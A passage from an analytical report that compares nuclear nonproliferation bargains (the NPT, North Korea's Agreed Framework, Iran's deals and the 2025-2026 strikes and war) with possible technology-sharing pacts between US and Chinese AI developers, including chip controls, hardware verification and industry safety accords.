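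Timing doesn't show whether technology or sanctions led states to show restraint either, because suppliers tightened their conditions in the same decade in which Congress made sanctions more automatic. Refusing nuclear fuel is also a sanction. A better test would compare states that depended on American trade but had no plans for nuclear power with states that wanted nuclear power but could buy it elsewhere. If the first group showed restraint and the second did not, sanctions would be the more likely cause. The opposite result would support the technology bargain.

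The evidence so far suggests that an offer of civilian technology helped make an unequal treaty acceptable and later gave some states a reason to join. Nobody has shown that the offer would have restrained the most capable states unless guarantees or threats backed it.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty has 191 parties, which meet about every five years to review it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the latest conference ended in New York in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The legal obligations remain in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

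The immediate obstacle was a line in the final draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president then asked for agreement at least on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

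Flatoff and Kimball report disputes mainly over Iran, Ukraine and disarmament, with little sign of any over civilian technology. Members may be content with what they receive under Article IV, or they may now care more about other issues.

Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. One principle removed was that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. This fits Coe and Vaynman's picture of great powers protecting a shared privilege.

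That cooperation has largely broken down on enforcement. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China voted against. Both can veto council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely. If joint pressure mainly held the treaty together, more members should now start to hedge or leave. If most do neither, explanations based on technology or alliances will look stronger.

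So far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Iran may be next. Members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By 23 November the chair of the parliament's national security committee had said that deputies could pass such a law urgently if Iran's leadership decided to leave, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry responded that the treaty applies to Iran as long as it remains a member. If Iran gave notice in December 2026, its withdrawal would take effect in March 2027.

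## Bargains with single states: North Korea and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers every non-nuclear member the same terms, but some states close to a bomb have bargained separately. North Korea made a deal with the United States in 1994, and Iran made one with six powers in 2015, but both deals collapsed. Scholars' theories differ on how close to a bomb a state has to be for such a deal to be possible.

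### How close a state must be

Stafford and Trager find that in some conditions a pact holds only when the gap is intermediate. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, also finds that the middle is best, in this case a partly developed nuclear programme, but for a different reason. A state that wants concessions in exchange for nuclear restraint has to convince the other side that it could build a bomb and that it won't if it gets what it asks for. As its programme grows, the threat becomes easier to believe and the promise harder.

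Suppose a concession would be worth 10 to the state, and that the state pays to prove its restraint only if the threat works.

| Programme | Chance that the threat works | Cost of proving restraint | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories only | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| First enrichment plant | 60% | 2 | 4.8 |
| Large enrichment plant | 90% | 7 | 2.7 |

Volpe argues that the best moment to bargain comes when a state can first enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb. The evidence comes from case studies. Japan hinted in the 1960s that it might keep its nuclear options open while pressing the United States to return Okinawa. South Korea sought plutonium in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving. North Korea demanded energy aid in the early 1990s.

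Volpe's earlier dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), compares North Korea in 1994 and 2007. The country was willing to promise restraint in 1994, when it had little capacity to make bomb material, but was reluctant to disable its programme in 2007, when it had much more. The comparison holds the country constant, but North Korea had tested a bomb in between, so its capacity was not the only thing that had changed.

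Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, predict nearly the reverse. They expect deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success, but not in between. An early version of their model, in Coe (2012), *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, explains part of this pattern. In that version, one state has the bomb and another must clear two technical hurdles to get one. Neither knows when the second state will clear the next hurdle, and the first sees its rival's progress only imperfectly. In each period, the first state can attack or offer its rival a share of whatever they are disputing.

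In this model, a deal can exist only if the two sides would otherwise risk a war, because avoiding the war creates the gain that compensates for restraint. If the watching state would tolerate a nuclear rival rather than fight, it does better to concede little now and more later than to reward restraint.

Coe's conditions also allow a deal only if the rival's weapons programme is neither too slow nor too fast. Suppose the watching state would win a war 95 per cent of the time today and 75 per cent of the time once its rival has the bomb. War would do each side damage worth 5 per cent of the disputed stakes in every period, the discount factor is 0.95, and the watching state has a 60 per cent chance per period of noticing secret weapons work. Once both sides know that the rival has completed the first stage, a deal is possible only if its chance of finishing the bomb is between about 5 and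 37.5 per cent a period. The watching state wouldn't fight over a slower programme, so its threat of war isn't credible. With a faster one, the rival is too likely to finish before being caught. If the chance of noticing is 90 per cent, the upper limit rises to about 47 per cent.

The prospect of a better deal later can lead a state to refuse one now. Suppose an early deal is worth 3 a year to the state, and a late one would be worth 6 a year but take five years of secret work to reach. With the same discount factor, the early deal is worth 60 today and the late one about 93. An attack during those five years would leave the state with nothing, so it refuses the early deal unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 35 per cent. The state knows that once it is close to a bomb, the watching state would rather offer the late deal than fight. Coe suggests that the watching state might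 fight anyway to protect its bargains with other countries.

Bas and Coe add that the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late deal, while only the threat of sanctions enforces an early one. This agrees with Miller's finding, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, that sanctions have deterred new weapons programmes but have not halted existing ones. Between these stages, then, sanctions may no longer be enough and the threat of attack may not yet be believable. Bas and Coe report that the record of past deals supports their predictions. But that record is short, and Coe warns that with so few programmes, and so much depending on chance, it provides only limited evidence about causes.

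### Whether the predictions conflict

The three theories use different measures of progress. Stafford and Trager look at how far the laggard is behind a leader that is still racing. Volpe looks at what a state can already produce, and Bas and Coe look at how much time the watching state thinks it has left.

North Korea in 1994 was in Volpe's sweet spot, because it had one small working reactor and a new plant for separating plutonium. It was also close to a bomb, which is when Bas and Coe expect a deal, because the plant could extract enough plutonium for several bombs from existing fuel within months. Both theories therefore predict a deal, so the case can't be used to choose between them. A better test would be a state that had just begun to enrich uranium but that foreign intelligence services placed many years from a bomb. Volpe would expect it to bargain from its strongest position,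 while Bas and Coe would expect no deal.

Bas and Coe also disagree with Volpe about terms. They expect a late deal to be more generous to the state than an early one, while Volpe expects the rewards to shrink as the programme matures. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because Volpe subtracts what the state must spend to prove its restraint, so a late deal could offer more than an early one and still leave the state with less.

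Japan is a difficult case for Bas and Coe's theory, because the United States was very unlikely to attack an ally over a civilian nuclear programme. The theory can include Japan only if the costly conflict that a deal avoids can be a dispute between allies.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. They found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped revive the talks, and the two governments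 signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva that October.

North Korea agreed to freeze the small reactor, two much larger ones it was building, its plutonium plant and its fuel factory. It would leave the spent rods in sealed storage under IAEA inspection. In return, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water reactors, and the United States would arrange supplies of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running.

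| Promise | Due | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on plutonium work | Within a month | Kept until December 2002 |
| Heavy fuel oil | 150,000 tonnes in the first year, then 500,000 a year | About 3.5 million tonnes delivered, often late |
| Two light-water reactors | Target date of 2003 | Concrete poured for the first in August 2002 |
| Lower barriers to trade | Within three months | Main American easing came in 2000 |
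| Full inspections | Before key reactor parts arrived | Stage never reached |

The payment in oil mostly worked. The United States paid in instalments that it could stop, and Congress had to fund them every year, which contributed to the delays. Volpe argues that North Korea's government depended on this energy for a time, which gave the United States a reason to believe North Korea's promise.

The sharing of technology failed. Light-water reactors were a sensible thing to share because they run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import, and because it is harder to divert plutonium from them unnoticed. But the framework made the reactors one very large delivery at the end of the process instead of a series of small ones. The suppliers had little to lose by being late, and North Korea could not easily tell an honest delay from a decision not to deliver. The same problem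 arises in a sharing pact when the leader's discoveries are hidden.

Monitoring worked where inspectors had access. They watched the frozen plants at Yongbyon for eight years, and in 1999 a US team visited a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri and found empty tunnels. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Centrifuges need no reactor and fit inside an ordinary-looking building, so cameras at Yongbyon could not reveal them.

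In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about enrichment. The United States said they admitted to it, but North Korea later denied that they had made the admission. The consortium suspended oil shipments in November. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It restarted the small reactor within weeks and later that year said it had separated the plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

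The threat to withhold oil therefore failed to stop North Korea's secret work, and cutting off the oil did not bring the country back into compliance. North Korea's own threat to resume plutonium production was real. After an eight-year halt, it did so in a few months, mainly because it still had the spent fuel and a working reactor. Two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, had decayed too far to finish. Their loss was probably the most lasting result of the freeze.

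### Who broke the framework

The United States says North Korea broke the deal first, because it sought centrifuges while still collecting the oil. The framework had committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. North Korea points to earlier grievances, the late reactors and the slow easing of sanctions, and to the hostility of the new American administration, which named it as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

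North Korea's dealings with Khan over centrifuges began in the 1990s, so a speech in 2002 cannot have caused them. By 2002, however, the reactors were already years behind schedule. North Korea might have wanted a second route to the bomb whatever the United States did, or it might have wanted a fallback because it expected the United States to break the agreement. Either motive would have led to the same secret purchases, and nobody outside its government can say which mattered more.

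Like a grim trigger, the American response also had the weakness of punishing a small breach as heavily as a large one. Enrichment was probably years from yielding a bomb, while the plutonium in the stored rods was months away. By stopping the oil over enrichment, the United States gave up its leverage over the plutonium. But continuing the shipments would have shown North Korea, and any state watching, that cheating goes unpunished. Offering more for a wider freeze would have been the kind of late deal that, in Coe's model, tempts states to break early ones.

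### Paying Iran to stop short

Iran's agreement of July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States relied much more on economic incentives. Iran's main benefit was relief from sanctions rather than a power station, although the deal included some technical help, such as redesigning a reactor at Arak. Iran continued to enrich uranium, but within limits. It could run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant, out of some 19,000 it had installed, and keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, which is suitable for power stations. The limits increased the time Iran would need to make the material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

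In Volpe's interpretation, the Iran deal shows that a state with an advanced nuclear program could still reassure others by making large concessions at the start for modest rewards. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled two-thirds of its centrifuges before the main sanctions ended. By Bas and Coe's measure, the deal came late and so should have been generous to Iran. It let Iran keep enriching uranium, which the United States had long opposed, so the result partly fits both theories.

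The Iran deal avoided the worst fault of the Agreed Framework, because neither side had to wait eight years for a single delivery. Its own flaw was that the limits on centrifuges and enrichment were to expire after ten and fifteen years, which gave both sides a reason to prepare for those dates. The deal did not last long enough to show whether expecting the limits to end would lead either side to stop cooperating early.

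In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. His administration objected to the deal's expiry dates and to its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and allied militias. In a sharing pact's terms, the leader stopped providing the promised benefits while the laggard was complying. The model treats each state as one player with fixed aims, so it cannot account for an election that replaces a government willing to keep a deal with one that wants to leave it.

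CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, argued that sanctions will remain useful only if states actually receive the benefits they are promised for nuclear restraint. It recommended that Congress and the executive consult more closely on such deals, so that later sanctions would be less likely to violate them.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. It then retaliated by exceeding the limits in steps, and in 2021 it reached 60 per cent enrichment, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. Its uranium stockpile was still growing in June 2024, and it had not restored the accreditation of several inspectors, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). That November the Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Analysis of IAEA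 Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that Iran was producing uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent far beyond its civilian needs.

Iran carried out its threat to resume the race slowly enough that the United States could still return to the deal. This hurt the United States but did not bring it back. It also brought Iran closer to the point where another government might decide to attack it.

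### When the leader can attack

Stafford and Trager's model leaves out attacks, which real leaders can launch. Adding this option to the draft's main example changes the result.

Suppose the leader could permanently remove the laggard from the race by attacking it. Researching alone is worth 72.16 to the leader and the pact 37.18, so a leader two discoveries ahead would prefer an attack to the pact if its losses from attacking were below 34.98. The threat of an attack might be enough. If the leader withheld a discovery, it would be three ahead, where an open race is worth 27.3 to it, so it would answer renewed research with an attack as long as its losses were no more than about 44.8. A laggard that knows this stays idle, because racing would only provoke the attack. The leader can then keep everything, and the pact fails whatever the size of the lead.

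Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?* also concludes that a state that fears a preventive war will not build nuclear weapons, even without concessions.

Coe's model seems to contradict this, since a deal there requires a threat of war, but the weaker state in that model has less to lose from war. The watching state offers it so little that it would do no worse by fighting, so the danger of war alone does not stop its programme. It stops only if peace also brings something extra that it would forfeit by cheating. In the sharing model, the threat is enough because a laggard would rather sit out than be attacked.

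An unreliable attack is much less attractive. If it had only an even chance of working, and failure left the two sides racing from the same gap, a leader two ahead would prefer it to the pact only at a cost below about 11. States that attack nuclear programs usually face such odds, since bombs can destroy a plant but not the knowledge of how to rebuild it.

States that do consider an attack have reason to delay it. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the state watching a nuclear programme waits until a bomb seems imminent, since the programme may stall before then. According to a summary of their figures in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), the likelihood of an attack was about 6 per cent when success seemed less than four years away and 1.9 per cent when it seemed further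 off.

Waiting depends on good information. Suppose a programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of passing a hurdle that outsiders cannot see. A government that hears nothing should put the chance that the programme has passed it at 20 per cent after one year and 67 per cent after five, ignoring the possibility that the bomb is already finished. Suspicion grows without new evidence, and in Coe's model it can lead to war against a state that had made no progress.

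### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat of attack also has to be conditional. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that a target gives in only if it believes that doing so will spare it, and that the steps a government takes to make its threat believable often weaken this belief. This problem, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, may help explain why powerful states often fail to coerce others. American threats have worked 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts.

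The target's choice depends on how much complying lowers its risk of attack. Suppose it would lose 100 from an attack and 22 from abandoning its programme. If the chance of attack is 30 per cent when it defies and 5 per cent when it complies, compliance reduces its expected loss from attack by 25, so it complies. Now suppose a military build-up raises those chances to 60 and 40 per cent. The threat is twice as believable, but compliance reduces the expected loss by only 20, which is less than the 22 it would lose by abandoning the programme, so the target defies.

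Pauly finds several reasons for a target to doubt that compliance will protect it. The coercer may threaten the same punishment over other demands, another government may attack whatever the coercer promises, or a confession may invite new accusations. A coercer can respond by separating its demands, restraining other governments that might attack, and showing the target what the coercer already knows.

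Libya provides some of Pauly's evidence. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi asked for more assurance that disarming would not lead to an attack. Britain and the United States shared intelligence on Libya's purchases from the Khan network and kept likely spoilers out of the talks, and Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Eight years later, American and British air power helped topple Qaddafi.

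Iran still signed its own deal in 2015. Pauly attributes this partly to the Obama administration's decision to separate the nuclear programme from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and notes that Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded. That timing is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions. But Pauly also finds that Iran scaled back weapons work in 2003 under severe threats and without any effort to reassure it, although its concessions were partial and it moved some activities out of sight.

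### From the 2025 strikes to the 2026 war

By 2025 Iran had much of what the 2015 deal was meant to prevent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement that June, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States later bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan.

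The strikes seriously damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the outside world unable to see what remained. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped, but the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived. Iran agreed in Cairo that September to resume inspections. PBS reported that it stopped carrying out the agreement after European powers brought back United Nations sanctions the same month.

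In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression had made normal inspections untenable, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The newspaper also reported the agency's last figure for Iran's stock of enriched material, 440.9 kilograms. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had warned that this stock could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but said this did not mean Iran had one, PBS reported. Without access, inspectors were relying on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles near a tunnel where Iran stored enriched material.

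On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much larger war. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a nuclear agreement within 60 days. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to reopen the strait. The two sides agreed, at a minimum, to dilute the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, and left the question of enrichment for the final agreement. The United States committed to ending all sanctions and quickly issued a temporary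 licence for Iranian oil sales.

This memorandum lacked much of what Pauly considers necessary for assurance. It tied the nuclear question to shipping and to the fighting in Lebanon, so a dispute over either could cause the rest to fail. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said his country was not bound by it, and the International Bar Association's *US-Iran conflict appears intractable* describes Israeli opposition as its first setback. Trump meanwhile threatened to resume attacks if the talks failed.

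As in 2002, each side says the other broke the deal. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships about two weeks after the announcement, and struck back. An Iranian source quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the United States had violated the memorandum within 48 hours. Trump declared it "over" on 7 July, and Iran's foreign ministry called it "suspended" a week later. The 60-day period ended on 17 August without an agreement.

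Neither side has treated the breach as final. Fortune (2026) reported that on 1 September, just after the first exchange of fire in a month, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to return to the June terms if the United States did the same. His offer is closer to the conditional forgiveness that earlier models allow than to a grim trigger. But an offer to return to a deal is worth little if each government expects the other to break it again.

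In December 2026 the talks remain stalled. The United States is blockading Iranian ports, and the two countries still exchange strikes, though ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the fighting as less intense than at the start. An Iranian naval commander said only five or six ships a day pass through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said negotiations could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if the United States was serious.

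The sharpest nuclear dispute is over the uranium Iran already has. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that the United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate this uranium and never resume enrichment. Araghchi is willing to discuss the stock enriched to 60 per cent but not its removal from the country, and asks what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's security council repeated the refusal in November.

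Each demand would take away what the other side relies on. The stock is Iran's fastest route to a bomb, so sending it abroad would remove Iran's main nuclear means of retaliating if the United States restored sanctions. If it stays, the United States and Israel have to trust inspectors who cannot yet reach it. Diluting it inside Iran would be a compromise, because Iran would keep the material but would have to enrich it again before it could build a weapon. Iran's enrichment plants are badly damaged, so that could take too long for the threat to deter much.

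## Whether AI rivals could make such a pact, and what it would prevent

In AI, the United States would be the leader and China the laggard. American companies have the most capable models, and the best Chinese models trail them by months. Under a sharing pact, China would stop its research on the most advanced systems. The United States would continue its research and, for each new result, share an older one with China.

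As of December 2026, the two governments have made public no agreement that contains such a trade. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement commits the governments to limit research, share technology or allow inspections.

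### The size of the gap

In the draft's main example, a pact holds when the laggard is about two discoveries behind. Comparisons of AI models usually give the gap in months, as the time a Chinese model takes to match an American model's test score. If the leader makes a discovery every three months, a six-month gap is two discoveries, and a pact could hold. If the leader makes one every two months, the same gap is three discoveries, and the leader would do better to withhold. There is no agreed way to count discoveries in AI, so knowing the gap in months isn't enough to determine whether a pact is possible.

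Test scores also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't yet released, and they are a weak guide to how fast each country could move next. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and GDP into one measure of the gap. That measure is suitable for modelling who will win, but a sharing pact needs a unit that the leader can hand over.

If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability as research proceeds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models progress from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the first half of the distance taking 15. By the paper's formulas, a rival three months behind trails by 4 per cent of the whole distance near the start and by about half of it when the leader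 finishes.

One-for-one sharing would hold the distance constant instead of the time needed to cover it. At full speed, a project needs three months to cover the first 4 per cent but only about four days to cover the last 4. Late in the race, neither side would have long to notice a breach and respond.

### Income from ordinary advances

Stafford and Trager point out that a state gains little from almost building a nuclear weapon, whereas AI research produces useful applications along the way, from defence to marking homework. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

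High income from ordinary discoveries makes a pact harder to sustain. Suppose a laggard would race no matter how far behind it was. The leader would then share with a distant laggard only if the harm it expects from that laggard's accidents is at least half the income from one discovery. This condition probably isn't met today, because American companies earn large sums from AI and accidents at Chinese laboratories have so far done the United States very little harm. In that case, the United States would share only if China were close enough to threaten its lead.

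The income also belongs to companies, while governments would make the pact. Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a form of sharing, so the US government could meet part of its obligation by licensing sales. Releasing research methods would be harder, because companies would want payment for giving up secrets that their domestic competitors also lack.

### Open models, copying and chips

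China already receives some American technology without a deal. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run the model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and so do some American ones. A developer that is behind can also, if it has access to a stronger model, train its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is called distillation.

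Both channels leave the leader with less to offer or withhold. They also let the laggard race faster, so a pact holds only if the gap between the two is wider.

Chip controls have the opposite effect. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China in 2022 to keep the Chinese military from using the chips to develop weapons. Suppose such controls lower the laggard's chance of a discovery in the main example from 0.40 to 0.30. The leader's payoff from breaking the pact includes the discovery it withholds. Solving the race equations again for a gap of two gives these values.

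| | Keep the pact | Break it and race |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard | −2.41 | −19.6 |
| Leader | 37.18 | 48.2 |

The laggard now has much more to gain from a pact, but the leader would withhold its technology at every gap. The laggard could change this by paying the leader. At a gap of two, a fee of 0.97 to 1.51 per period would keep both sides in the pact, which is roughly what the laggard saves by not doing research. Controls that slow China a good deal could therefore reverse the direction of payment, so that China would pay the United States for technology as well as stop its own work.

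The leader could instead relax the controls as part of the exchange. With more chips, the laggard could more believably threaten to race, which would make the leader's promise to keep sharing more believable too. But if the chips made the laggard even slightly faster than the leader, a laggard that was close behind would be tempted to race.

China could probably restart quickly after a pause if it kept its data centres. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the same chips can serve customers, improve capabilities or do safety research. A Chinese company could keep running existing models for its customers during a pact, then move the chips back to research if the United States cheated. Its engineers would also stay in practice with large systems, unlike the idle researchers in the sharing model. But because the chips can switch uses so easily, it would also be harder to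 tell whether China had stopped.

### What each side could check

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could prove facts about what a chip had computed, such as the size of a training run, and might also enforce agreed rules. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chips and data centres.

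The paper suggests thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent with 5,000. A government could also claim to have lost some chips and then use them in secret. To prevent this, the chips could require a licence that inspectors would not renew for missing chips.

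These tools would help the United States check that China had stopped large training runs. They would do less to show China when the United States had made a discovery, because a better algorithm need not change how much computing a laboratory does. Deliveries on a fixed schedule would make it unnecessary to count discoveries, though an unlucky leader might run out of things to share.

Secrecy about domestic rules also makes such a pact harder. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August produced a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. Because Washington is keeping the rules private, they can't reassure Beijing about what American laboratories are doing.

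### What could be shared apart from the frontier

A narrow product, such as a model that reads medical scans, would give China something useful without helping it much towards the milestone. General-purpose models are worth more, but they also write code and help with research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research becomes ten times as productive over the period the paper covers. By its formula, a model that is further along by a tenth of the way makes research about 26 per cent faster.

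A boost of that size would break most pacts. In the draft's main example, it would raise the laggard's chance of a discovery from 0.40 to about 0.50, and only a gap of ten or more would then keep the laggard out of the race. This comparison leaves out any speed-up the leader gets from its own newer models, so it overstates the problem if the leader's research also accelerates.

Technical limits on how China used a shared model would help only partly. According to the hardware paper, a chip probably could not detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Similarly, the same code could improve an online shop or a laboratory's next training run.

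### Access, vetoes and concessions

Some proposals, such as *Sharing the AI Windfall*, offer the benefits of AI, but not the underlying knowledge, in return for restraint. The hardware paper describes a form of access that the leader could not withdraw. Other states would run a leading model privately on their own chips, but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. The leader might charge a market price for this access.

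If access were permanent, the leader could no longer cut off everything at once. But the gap in know-how would keep widening, so in the draft's main example, a deal that began at a gap of two would still unravel.

The paper also considers giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI computing, through licences that both must sign. A laggard could then demand that the leader slow down or share technology, even if the laggard was unable to race. This power would replace the threat to restart, which is the weakest part of a sharing pact. But the leader would have to accept that its rival could use the power for other purposes, and the paper warns that participants might use such vetoes to extract excessive concessions.

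Persistent rules in the hardware might also make some promises about what happens after the milestone believable. Laggards would probably want a guarantee that nobody could get too far ahead, but leaders would prefer to promise only that they won't threaten other states' sovereignty. According to the paper, a laggard would probably press for the stronger guarantee early, while it still has economic and military leverage.

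In a treaty that restrains both sides, the laggard may have to make concessions to the leader. The paper sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 for each side and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state prefers the treaty when

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5, an open race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would win 80 per cent of the races that avoid catastrophe. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard. The leader would refuse a pact on equal terms, which would be worth 1 to each side, but the laggard could offer it a little over 0.08 and still do much better than by racing. If the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, the leader would join without a concession.

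In a sharing pact, it is usually the leader that compensates the laggard. The chip-control example is an exception because the laggard's threat has become too weak to earn it anything.

### Agreements among firms

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes AI chips. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company is to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. No company stops research or shares discoveries under it.

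The paper applies a model of three racing laboratories to the accord. In the model, a racing laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083. If the laboratories had to move together under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The chance of taking the commercial prize from rivals accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. The accord does not change that chance, so in the model it does not slow the race.

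Audits could still reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety research. In the model, a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure the paper takes from a forecasting group's worked example. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the laboratories would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower it to 4 per cent.

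A company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent. The model fits these responses to an assumed racing speed, so they illustrate the incentives rather than predict what the companies would do.

Complete sharing would change the incentives much more than the pact does. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger added by its own research. In the model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. The pact doesn't slow them to that pace, because the leader keeps its newest discoveries and its lead.

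Antitrust law would also be an obstacle to a sharing pact between firms. One company would stop competing in return for another's technology, which competition authorities might treat as an agreement to divide the market. The paper notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a scheme in which laboratories share resources without having to stop development. A broker would pair laboratories whose computing power, data or methods complement each other. Laboratories would join voluntarily and pay a fee for each deal. The broker would spend the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Because cooperation would speed up the laboratories' work and so bring danger sooner, the fee is meant to equal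 the expected extra damage.

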